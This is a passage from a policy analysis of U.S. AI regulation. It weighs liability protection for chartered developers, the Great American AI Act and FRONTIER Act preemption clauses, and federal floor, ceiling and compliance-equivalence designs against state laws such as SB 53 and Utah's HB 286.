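The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) would have had a state agency license IVOs, but it contained no liability protection. Legislators reduced it to a bill requiring a study, which passed 84–14 and 40–0, according to Fathom (2026). Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it in April. The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) lists what the state's technology commission must examine, including ways to measure risk, other states' practices and the cost to the state. Liability protection is not on the list. The report was due on November 1, but the commission does not appear to have published it as of early December. Connecticut's legislature has also passed a bill with a voluntary IVO pilot program, which Fathom counts as the second state success for its model.

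Fathom has celebrated the signing of two state laws, in California and Virginia, but neither protects companies from liability. It has thus found it easier to persuade legislators that independent assessors are valuable than to persuade them to give up residents' legal claims against companies.

### When a state grants the protection

In Ball's plan, the legislature fixes the liability protection and every certified developer receives the same amount, so a private body can offer lower fees or better tests but not more immunity. Replacing the private bodies with states could change that, because Hodges and Cochrane leave open whether Congress or the grantor would decide how much protection a charter brings. If each state decided, Texas could attract developers by offering immunity where Ohio offered only a presumption. Congress could prevent this by writing one form of protection into the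 federal statute and leaving the states to compete over safety rules.

A dual charter would also change who loses their claims. Ohio's HB 628 would generally leave a Californian injured at home free to sue under California law, but under a dual charter that person could lose the claim because of an agreement between xAI and Texas officials. Ball also wants one national standard, ideally set by federal law, but in his plan Congress itself would decide what Californians give up.

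A lax state would be harder to punish than a lax private body. A commission can put a private certifier out of business. Ohio's bill would require the attorney general to revoke an IVO's license after a verified product caused material harm of the kind the IVO was licensed to prevent, though the attorney general could first let the IVO fix the problem. Congress could authorize a federal agency to suspend a state's power to issue charters, but the state's members of Congress would probably fight any suspension. A state would also embarrass itself by suing a company over a chatbot the state had approved as safe.

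States do have advantages over private certifiers, because they can compel companies to produce documents and voters can remove their officials. A state could also set a charter's terms and hire licensed private assessors to do the testing, much as Ohio's attorney general would rely on IVOs. Hiring assessors would help a state with few AI experts, but it would not make the state more willing to reject an important applicant.

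### When joining pays

If lower liability is the only benefit, a company gains from joining if the liability it avoids (*p* × *L*) exceeds the cost of meeting the charter's conditions (*C*), where *L* is the liability it expects without a charter and *p* is the share that the charter removes.

Suppose a developer expects to pay $40 million a year in damages and legal costs, and a charter would cut that in half. If compliance costs $10 million a year, the developer saves a net $10 million by joining. On the same terms, any company that expects more than $20 million a year in liability would save money by joining.

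The table compares three companies of the same size, with invented figures in millions of dollars a year.

| Company | Expected liability | Liability avoided | Cost of compliance | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12 | 6 | 10 | −4 |
| Average | 40 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky | 100 | 50 | 10 | 40 |

Risky companies gain the most from liability protection, so they opt in while careful ones stay out. Economists call this adverse selection. It also occurs in insurance, where the people most likely to make claims are the most eager to buy a policy. The point holds only when one compares companies of similar size, because a company with a hundred million users may expect many lawsuits even if its chatbot is unusually safe.

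Joining also gives a company less reason to become safer. A filter that costs $7 million might prevent $10 million in liability, so a company without a charter would save $3 million by buying it. If a charter removed half the company's liability, the filter would prevent only $5 million in liability. The company would then lose $2 million by buying it, and would do so only if the charter required it. The Senate Judiciary Committee raised this concern about SB 813, warning that certified companies would do the minimum needed for certification.

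A grantor can change the result by making compliance cost more for companies that have more to fix. Suppose the charter required the risky company to correct its chatbot's worst behavior before joining. If that cost an extra $20 million, the company would still join, and the public would get a safer product. If it cost an extra $45 million, the total of $55 million would exceed the $50 million benefit, so the company would stay out and remain fully liable. Either result is better for the public than letting the company join without correcting the behavior.

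Several other conditions would help:

- The grantor tests the product before protection begins, and the protection covers only injuries that occur afterward. A company then cannot join to escape claims over an accident that has already happened.
- The protection covers only the risks that the grantor tested, as in Ohio's bill.
- A company loses its protection for past injuries as well as future ones if it misled the grantor.
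- The company carries insurance, so that an insurer charges it more if its product is dangerous.
- Each company pays into a fund for injured people, and its payments rise with the harm its products cause.

Insurance works only alongside liability, because an insurer has no reason to charge a dangerous company more if the company is immune from the claims the policy covers. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, call insurance a complement to clear tort liability rather than a replacement for it. A compensation fund could work without liability and could pay people faster than a court would, but someone would have to decide which injuries a chatbot had caused.

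Nobody can put real numbers into the formula yet. Expected liability is uncertain because courts have yet to decide most of the pending suits against developers. That uncertainty may make protection attractive, since a company might pay to avoid a small chance of a ruinous verdict. Testing costs are slightly better known. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 in computing credits to investigate an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The attack involved an OpenAI model. That sum is small for a large developer, so most of the cost of a strict charter would probably come from changing or delaying products. OpenAI provided the credits free, which shows how easily an outside investigator can come to depend on the company it is investigating.

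### Whether a charter needs a shield

Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes offering liability protection in return for opting in. It argues that complying with a federal system for regulating AI should create no immunity, safe harbor or presumption against liability under state law. It also wants the safety standards to be mandatory, so companies would not need a reward for adopting them. Congress could also make the use of independent verification organizations (IVOs) mandatory. A House discussion draft would require large frontier developers to hire them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

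Supporters of a voluntary system can reply that no company would accept a charter that gives it nothing in return. In the formula, a company never benefits on balance from a charter that removes no liability. But companies have other reasons to accept scrutiny. The Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be reward enough, and leading developers have agreed to voluntary federal testing without any liability protection. Those agreements are a limited precedent, though, because they do not commit a developer to meet a safety standard.

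The dual charter also offers companies relief from other states' rules, which SB 813 could not. For a developer with one chatbot and users in fifty states, that relief might be enough reason to seek a charter even if every injured user kept the right to sue. Congress could therefore start with charters that leave tort claims alone, and add liability protection later if too few companies applied. Removing protection later would be harder than adding it, because chartered companies would lobby to keep it.

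Ball has become less insistent on changing liability law soon. In a later proposal, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he wrote that the existing common law of liability, which judges develop case by case, would probably serve AI well for the next few years and perhaps much longer, though a healthy AI industry might eventually need major changes to it. Once California begins designating IVOs, companies there will be able to seek an assessment that brings them almost no legal protection, which may provide some evidence of whether companies will opt in without that reward.

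## Dividing duties by subject: how models are built and how they are used

Companies can decline a charter, so it has to offer them a reward. Congress could instead make its rules mandatory and give each level of government its own subjects to regulate. In the best-known version of this plan, Washington regulates how companies develop AI models, and the states regulate how people and businesses use them. Charter shopping would be impossible because developers could not choose their regulator. Courts would have to decide which state rules concern development and which concern use.

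### Why development and use might need different regulators

Development is the work a company does before it releases a model, such as training it and testing it for dangerous abilities. Use is what happens after release, such as a bank screening loan applicants with the model or a teenager confiding in a chatbot built on it.

The main argument for the split is that state rules on training a single nationwide model could conflict, while the harm from using a model happens to particular people in particular places. The venture capital firm a16z has made this case in several essays. It has an interest in the outcome because the split would free the companies it invests in from state rules on how they build their products.

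Expertise is another reason. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that only the federal government has the staff and legal authority to run a complicated technical program for frontier models. He cites Illinois's new audits, for which developers will choose and pay their own auditors. Auditors may compete to cause developers the least trouble, and the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write rules against this. Bullock also says that xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a cursory, general safety framework, and that the state has no realistic way to demand a better one.

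Dividing duties this way is difficult because behavior that harms users often begins in training. Chatbots tend to flatter people, for example, partly because of how companies tune them during development, but teenagers encounter the flattery when they use the product. If a state forbids chatbots to flatter children, it is regulating a product sold within its borders, yet a company might have to retrain its model to comply.

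Dean Ball's *Be It Enacted*, written as a draft statute, avoided some of this difficulty. It would have temporarily stopped states from legislating on a short list of subjects and required the largest developers to publish their safety plans. A court applying a list asks what a state law is about, so it doesn't have to decide whether the law affects a model's development or its use, which is hard because many laws affect both. Congress's two main attempts in 2026 began with the line between development and use and then moved to a list.

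### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft, a text published for comment before formal introduction. It would have barred states from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." The bar would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. In exchange, the draft would have created federal rules on catastrophic risk much like those of California, New York and Illinois, and a federal system for licensing the private assessors known as IVOs.

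The draft defined development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including setting training goals, changing the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. A company that fine-tuned an existing model counted as the developer of the resulting model. Updating a popular chatbot could therefore count as development even if the chatbot had been on sale for years.

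States would have kept three kinds of law:

- laws of general applicability, such as civil rights statutes
- remedies under the common law, including product liability claims
- laws on activities that occur when a company deploys a model or afterward, including the offering of products built on it

Trahan's office wrote in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "federalize" the three state frontier laws but "preempt" California's AB 2013, on training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks. The draft itself made no such distinction and would have displaced them all through one clause. Their replacements differed, however, because companies would have faced mandatory federal rules on catastrophic risk, while the office promised only voluntary standards in place of the watermark rules.

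State legislators from both parties objected quickly. On June 16, 203 of them, from 42 states, asked Congress to reject the clause, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026). Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI bill failed after the White House opposed it, also signed.

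The legislators argued that the draft would override state laws without creating a federal framework to replace them. This criticism was unfair to the draft's provisions on catastrophic risk, which were stricter than the states' in some respects. It was reasonable on other subjects, such as discrimination and privacy, where a state might want to regulate how companies build models and the draft contained no equivalent federal rule. The legislators also predicted that technology companies would use the clause in court against laws that Congress had not meant to displace.

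Bullock's analysis supports that prediction. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so courts would have no direct precedent. He considers the phrase narrower than "relating to," which can reach any law with a connection to the subject. It is broader than "expressly regulates," the phrase in the federal spam law, under which courts look only at what a state law regulates on its face. He expects courts to consider a law's practical effect as well as its wording.

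His main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and argued that it was regulating sales. The Supreme Court ruled against the state because the ban in effect dictated how slaughterhouses operated. California later won the *Ross* case over pig enclosures partly because no federal statute barred its law. If the June draft had taken effect, a state defending a chatbot law might have been in the same position as California in *Harris*.

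Bullock thought that under this test the draft would almost certainly displace AB 2013 and even the lighter law Colorado had adopted in May under federal pressure. He also listed a Texas law that forbids developing an AI system with intent to produce child sexual abuse material, although general laws against such material would have remained.

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but judged it "net-negative" because of the preemption clause. He worried most about laws that states had not yet written. As models became more dangerous from 2027 to 2029, states would probably want stronger rules on development, which the clause would forbid. Congress passes AI laws much less readily than states do, so the country could be left with rules designed for 2026. Bullock had warned in an earlier article, *AI Federalism* (2025), that nobody could settle the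 division of authority over AI all at once.

He suggested a narrower trade in which Congress would override state rules on catastrophic risk only where it set federal rules on the same subject. He thought most AI safety advocates would accept that.

### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Obernolte and Trahan moved most of the way to that exchange within seven weeks. On July 23 they introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Democrats and two more Republicans, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors have since begun rewriting its preemption clause. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below.

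| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
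| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Retain a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, estimates that roughly five companies are in the top tier. The June draft based duties on revenue alone, so a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could have trained frontier models without any duties. The July bill closes that gap only in the bottom tier. In the other tiers, a company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds, as Daniel King points out. King is a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors the bill. A developer that spent $12 billion but earned $4 billion would not need an IVO.

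King also objects that the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models could fall outside the law, and only Congress could bring them back in.

### Audits, IVOs and emergency orders

If a developer's framework promises to test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, the auditor checks that the developer ran the tests. The IVO judges whether the tests and the safeguards are good enough, and reports to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months.

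Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An IVO could find this standard hard to apply because its staff might be able to estimate the danger from a biological weapon but have no sound way to value a model's contribution to medicine or the economy. A very useful model could also pass while posing more danger than a less useful one that failed.

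If the IVO recommends changes, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether that is adequate. The bill sets no express penalty for rejecting the advice. Bullock had criticized the June draft for a similar weakness. But an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including its use inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making a new finding based on current facts. The company could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

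This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would replace improvised actions such as the export controls of June 2026 with a process that a company can challenge. A future administration might try to avoid the process by giving a different national security reason.

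Unlike Hodges and Cochrane's charter or Ohio's HB 628, the bill gives developers no protection from lawsuits, but it does protect the IVOs. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue the IVO that had assessed the model only for death or serious injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence of willful misconduct. Lawsuits would therefore put little pressure on IVOs to be careful, so that pressure would have to come from the threat of losing their licenses.

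The argument from federal expertise also depends on money the bill does not provide. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for the federal testing center that would have run the system. The July bill gives the work to a new under secretary of commerce but authorizes no funds beyond registration fees. An underfunded federal office might supervise developers no better than a state would.

Even so, many critics of the June draft were pleased. King reports that Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced." Bullock had already admired the federal rules in the June draft and objected mainly to the breadth of its preemption, so this praise is less of a reversal than it sounds. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* was more critical, noting that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to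 report violations. The sponsors dropped the June draft's ban on retaliation against employees who reported violations of federal AI law. States could still ban such retaliation, because it is outside the subjects on which the bill limits them.

### Does "new" spare existing state laws?

The bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

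- disclosures about catastrophic risk
- outside audits and verification concerning catastrophic risk
- reports to governments about safety incidents

It does not define "new." The fate of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 depends on that word.

An obligation may count as "new" if a state creates it after the federal act becomes law. King appears to read the clause this way, writing that it preempts new state rules. The change from the June draft supports him. That draft barred states from continuing existing laws in effect, but the July bill omits those words and adds "new." If Congress meant to remove every state obligation in the three areas, it could have left "new" out.

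Trahan's office gives the opposite account. Its *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act says the clause targets closely related state laws, and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples. In a press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office promised a uniform national standard, and the standard would hardly be uniform if three states kept their own. On this reading, "new" means additional to what federal law requires. The clause bars states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which fits this reading, but the ban on enforcement would also be needed to stop a state from enforcing a law it passed in defiance of Congress.

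The wording favors keeping the existing laws in force, although the sponsors' stated purpose favors preempting them. Courts usually give the text more weight than a sponsor's summary. But the states could not count on a court to resolve doubts in their favor, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that it does not presume against preemption when a statute has an express preemption clause.

Neither interpretation is simple to apply. If "new" refers to time, a court would have to decide whether Illinois's audit requirement, enacted in 2026 but not binding until 2028, counts as new. New York's regulator could also issue rules next year under a statute already in force, and a developer could argue that those rules are new even though the statute is not.

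If "new" means additional to federal law, the same state law might bind one company and not another. Suppose a frontier developer earned $600 million last year but has spent only $800 million on AI development in three years. California would treat it as large and require a safety framework, while the federal bill would not. California's requirement would then be additional, and so invalid. OpenAI would need a framework under both laws, so California's requirement might be valid for OpenAI because it would add little.

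Congress could prevent most of these disputes by naming the state laws it wants to displace or setting a cutoff date. The disputes would also matter less if the three states designated the federal rules as equivalent to their own.

### Does the bar expire?

The FRONTIER Act's bar on state laws has no expiration date, while the one in the June draft would have ended after three years. Trahan's office had defended that limit as a way to keep Congress engaged with the subject. The July bill removes that pressure, though it also restrains the states on far fewer subjects. Bullock's fear that Congress would freeze the rules of 2026 still applies to state laws on catastrophic risk.

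The Canary Institute's post also warns that nothing in the bill makes its bar on state rules depend on the federal duties that justify it. If a court struck down the disclosure requirements, perhaps because they compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, states might still be unable to impose their own. The post proposes a one-sentence amendment to link the bar to the federal duties.

The danger is real, but the bar on state laws might not survive without the federal duties. Congress cannot forbid states to legislate unless it also regulates private companies. A state could argue that, once the federal duties were gone, the bill only gave orders to the states. The federal government could answer that the bill still regulated developers through IVOs and emergency orders. The proposed amendment would avoid this dispute.

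### Four hard cases

Four state measures show how much it matters whether Congress separates development from use or lists the subjects it wants to control. Two are California statutes, one is a type of rule found in several states, and one is the Utah bill that Fiefia failed to pass.

| State measure | Would it survive the June draft? | Would it survive the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013, on training data | Probably not | Probably |
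| SB 942, on watermarks | Only in part, according to Trahan's office | Probably |
| A chatbot child-safety rule that forces retraining | Unclear | Yes |
| HB 286, on catastrophic risk | Probably not | No |
| HB 286, on child protection | Unclear | Probably |

AB 2013 requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. It does not tell them which data to use, so a court reading only its wording might have called it a disclosure law rather than a regulation of development. Both Bullock and Trahan's office thought the June draft would displace it anyway. The office reasoned that the law burdens start-ups and open-source developers as well as frontier companies.

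The FRONTIER Act covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. People usually want to know about training data for other reasons, such as to find out whether a company copied their books or photographs. AB 2013 would therefore probably survive even if "new" included existing laws. The Act might still preempt an amendment that required companies to disclose whether they had trained a model on data about dangerous viruses.

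SB 942 requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to mark the images, audio and video their systems generate. A company can train its model to embed the mark or use separate software to add it afterward. A rule on marks could therefore regulate development at one company and use at another. Trahan's office expected the June draft to displace part of SB 942 but did not say which part. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem because labeling a picture ordinarily has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

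Lawyers disagreed about child-safety rules. To comply with the rule on emotional dependence in Adam's Law, for example, a developer might filter out certain replies or keep children off the service. But if filters failed and the developer wanted to keep its young users, it might have to retrain the model.

The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that the June draft would not affect laws on companion chatbots. Bullock thought it might preempt some of them. His example was Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, which on its face regulates companies that operate chatbots, though realistically they may be able to comply only by changing how models are trained. DLA Piper has the better argument where a filter would be enough to comply, because the draft expressly preserved laws on offering a product. Bullock's concern is stronger where only retraining would be enough,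 since the state would then be requiring a change in development, much as California had required a change in slaughterhouses.

The result would have been perverse, because a state could have regulated a minor problem that a filter can fix but not a serious one rooted in the model itself. A company would also have had an incentive to tell the court that filters were useless to escape the state's rule.

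The FRONTIER Act would let states ban harmful replies, because its bar on state rules covers disclosures, audits and incident reports. The bill also expressly preserves state laws that protect minors from harm by AI systems, including rules on self-harm content and parental controls. Another clause preserves state rules on businesses that deploy AI, but only if those rules impose no obligations on how developers train or release models. The clause on minors has no such condition, so a state could even require developers to retrain a model to protect children.

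Utah's HB 286 would have required frontier developers to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risk and for protecting children. Under the FRONTIER Act, Utah could probably still require the plan on child protection, but not the one on catastrophic risk. The dispute over "new" would not help the state because Utah never enacted HB 286. If a developer wrote a single plan that covered both subjects, Utah might be able to require only the part on child protection.

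A list also creates hard cases. Suppose a state required developers to report every suicide in which a chatbot may have played a part. The bill's definition of incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not clearly require a catastrophe. Its examples include a serious failure of a safety measure. A state could demand reports about children under the clause on minors, but a developer could argue that federal law blocked the same reports about adults. The state could answer that the definition is headed "Frontier AI Incident Reporting" and that most of the bill is about catastrophes. It would be safer for Congress to write the limit to catastrophes into the definition.

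The bar on state law also covers more companies than the federal duties do. It protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the duties apply only above 10^26 operations. A small company could train a specialized model for designing viruses with far less computing power than that. It would have no duties under the FRONTIER Act, and a state that required it to disclose its safety tests could face a claim that the act forbids the requirement. Congress could close this gap by applying the bar only to developers that the federal duties cover.

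## Federal floors, ceilings and conditional preemption

For any subject it regulates, Congress must also decide whether its rules are a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would have stopped states from adding new duties in three areas. In November, Representative Trahan began replacing that ban with a floor, which would require someone to decide which state laws protect the public more than the federal law does.

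### One deadline under two designs

Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while New York kept its 72-hour deadline. On the morning of June 1, a developer learns that it has lost control of one of its models. The table shows when a report would be due under the law that applied in each state.

| Federal law | New York, with a 72-hour rule | A state with a 30-day rule | A state with no rule |
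|---|---|---|---|
| None | June 4 | July 1 | No report due |
| 15-day floor | June 4 | June 16 | June 16 |
| 15-day deadline that is also a ceiling | June 16 | June 16 | June 16 |

The two federal designs produce different results only in New York. Under the floor, a developer with a nationwide chatbot would have to report there by June 4, whatever the other states required. That report would go to a New York office, so federal officials might still hear nothing until June 16. A strict state deadline speeds up the federal response only if the state shares what it learns.

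The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it has enough facts to reasonably believe that one occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. New York's general deadline is also 72 hours, and California's is 15 days, so neither state would lose much today under a federal ceiling. The ceiling would matter if a state later concluded that 72 hours was too long to wait for news of an escaped model.

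Some ceilings are much stricter. The Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026) describes a draft food bill that would displace any state requirement "not identical to" the federal one. Several states could lose their limits on PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals, in food packaging because those limits are tougher than federal law.

### Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act

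On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaces the bar on "new substantive obligations" with "floor preemption," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revised bill would preempt weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. As of early December, she did not appear to have released the full text. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

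Trahan's version differs somewhat from an ordinary floor because it would preempt California's weaker reporting rule. When a state's minimum wage is below the federal one, the state law can remain in force and employers pay the higher wage. By the same logic, a developer could file a federal report within 72 hours and a second report with California within 15 days. Preempting California's rule would spare the developer the second filing, but it could leave California without a report of its own. The July bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports. California's reports now go to its Office of Emergency Services, so the attorney general would have to forward the federal reports to that office.

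Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, has not yet agreed to the changes, and Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without him. In July his office promised a uniform national standard, which a federal floor would provide only if the states chose not to exceed it.

The election has made his agreement less necessary in the House. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted in June that if Democrats won the chamber, they would probably advance their own framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. In the Senate, where Democrats will still need some Republican votes, negotiators were working on a different trade before the election. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government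 block dangerous models, but would also override state AI laws.

President Trump is another obstacle. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he has resisted measures that could hinder the industry. At a Washington panel on December 1, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia both doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive AI law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

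### Stricter on one point, looser on another

Fiefia's own bill shows why "more protective" is a difficult test to apply. Utah's HB 286, which he plans to bring back in 2027, would have given developers 15 days to report safety incidents, far longer than the July federal bill allows. But Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that HB 286 also had two protections the federal bill lacked. Whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue, and large developers would have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach.

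If Congress compared whole laws, Utah could argue that these extra protections outweigh the slow deadline, and it might then keep a 15-day rule that is clearly weaker than the federal one. Or a court might find the whole law weaker, and Utah would lose the protections along with the deadline. Comparing one provision at a time avoids both results, because the federal deadline would replace the 15-day one while the child protection plan and the right to sue would remain in force.

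A single state provision can also be stricter than the federal rule in one respect and weaker in another. For example, a state might require reports within 24 hours, but only about incidents that have injured someone, while the federal rule allows 72 hours but also covers a loss of control that hurts nobody. Neither rule is more protective overall. Congress could still combine them, so that a developer reports injuries within 24 hours and everything else the federal rule covers within 72. The drawback is that companies would follow a combination that no legislature had voted for.

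Some protections work against each other and cannot be combined this way. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, gave an example at the December panel. Some online safety laws require a service to verify its users' ages but limit the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. Stricter state age checks might protect children better but reduce everyone's privacy. A test based on which law is "more protective" would have to specify whom the law protects and from what.

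### Court, agency or list

If the final bill does not say who applies the test, courts will. A developer would refuse to comply with a state law, or sue to block it, and a judge would compare the text of that law with the federal one. Judges are independent of both the state and the administration, and they are used to reading statutes. But they are slow. Three years after Colorado opted out of interest-rate exporting, courts had still not settled what the opt-out covers. A similar case about a frontier model could outlast several generations of models. Judges would also struggle with technical questions, such as whether a state's required test for dangerous abilities is better than the federal one.

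An agency could answer sooner, even before a state law took effect. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau already does something similar for electronic payments, where federal law lets more protective state laws stand. In 2013 it compared Maine's and Tennessee's laws on unclaimed gift cards with a federal rule that keeps the money on a card good for at least five years. It decided that federal law displaced one Tennessee provision, which could let issuers stop honoring a card after two years, and found no basis for displacing Maine's law. The comparison was fairly easy because much of it involved comparing numbers of years.

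For AI, the natural agency is the Commerce Department, where the July bill places a new under secretary for AI security. States would have reason to distrust the department, since President Trump has already told it to identify "onerous" state AI laws. A different administration might approve everything a state proposed. Congress could limit the danger by requiring the department to explain its decisions in writing and letting states appeal them in court.

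The third option is for Congress to do the comparison itself and list the state laws, or parts of them, that survive, so that everyone would know the answer on the first day. Congress can also describe the laws it wants to spare without naming them. The food bill exempts requirements that a state's voters adopted by initiative or referendum before September 1997, which would save California's Proposition 65, a law best known for its warnings about toxic chemicals. But a list can include only laws that already exist, so HB 286 would not be on it. If California amended SB 53, nobody could be sure that the exemption covered the new text.

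Congress could combine these methods by listing the provisions of the three existing frontier laws that survive and leaving later state laws to the courts, with the agency giving the judge a nonbinding technical opinion. It would also have to decide whether a challenged state law stays in force while the case is pending. Keeping the law in force seems the better default for reports and audits, because a developer loses little by filing a report it turns out not to have owed, while the public could miss a timely warning if the report isn't filed. The argument is weaker for a state rule that would force a company to retrain a model, since the company could not recover the cost by later winning in court.

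### State law that yields on conditions

Congress could also leave state laws in place and let companies satisfy a state requirement by complying with a federal duty, but only if the federal duty covers the same conduct and is at least as protective. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which opposes giving developers a liability shield, proposes this form of conditional preemption in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* and calls it "compliance equivalence."

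If the federal deadline were 72 hours, a developer that reported to Washington on time would also meet California's 15-day rule. If the federal deadline were 15 days, the developer would still have to report to New York within 72 hours.

ARI's and Trahan's proposals thus have the same effect on stricter state rules but differ on weaker ones. Trahan's would displace California's deadline, while ARI's would leave it in force. Under ARI's plan, a developer that never reported an incident would presumably have broken both laws, so California could act even if federal officials did nothing. If Congress later repealed the federal deadline, California's would still apply without a new vote by the state legislature.

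The condition also gives developers a reason to want strong federal rules, because a stricter federal rule satisfies more state rules. Under an ordinary ceiling, they have a reason to prefer weak federal rules, which displace strict state rules as completely as strong federal rules would.

ARI's plan would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A federal regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks and could update the standards, but not in a way that exposed the public to more risk. From the start, government examiners would check whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Private verifiers could later take over much of the compliance checking, but the government would still judge the frameworks themselves. The system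 would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

ARI does not specify who would judge equivalence, so its proposal has the same problem as the "more protective" test. Illinois, for example, requires an independent outside audit, while ARI would begin with government examiners. A developer could argue that a federal examiner is more independent than an auditor the company pays. Illinois could answer that its auditors, unlike federal examiners, are independent of the administration in Washington. Both arguments are reasonable, and the blueprint provides no way to choose between them.

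### State laws that accept a federal standard

SB 53 offers a similar exchange from the state's side, but only for incident reports. It works in three steps:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal standard does not have to require a report to California.
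2. A developer declares to the office that it intends to comply through the designated standard.
3. California then treats the developer as complying with its own reporting rule for as long as it meets the federal standard. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also violates SB 53.

The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying. Because guidance documents are eligible, California could enforce a standard that is only advisory under federal law. The developer would still have to publish the safety framework that SB 53 requires, regardless of federal law on frameworks.

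The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would probably qualify. Its deadline is much shorter than California's, and it appears to cover more incidents. Under the definition in a summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, any unauthorized access to a model's weights is a critical safety incident, while California counts it only if someone dies or is injured.

A Tennessee bill uses the same idea. According to StateScoop, it includes a provision for state officials to act if Congress passes a comparable federal standard for incident reporting.

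A clause of this kind needs no preemption by Congress. The state's own officials decide whether the federal standard is good enough, and they can change their minds. The disadvantage for developers is that each state decides separately, so California might accept a federal regime that Illinois rejects for lacking independent audits. ARI's plan would apply one test nationwide, so a company would not have to wait for each state to designate the federal rule.

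### What the developers ask for

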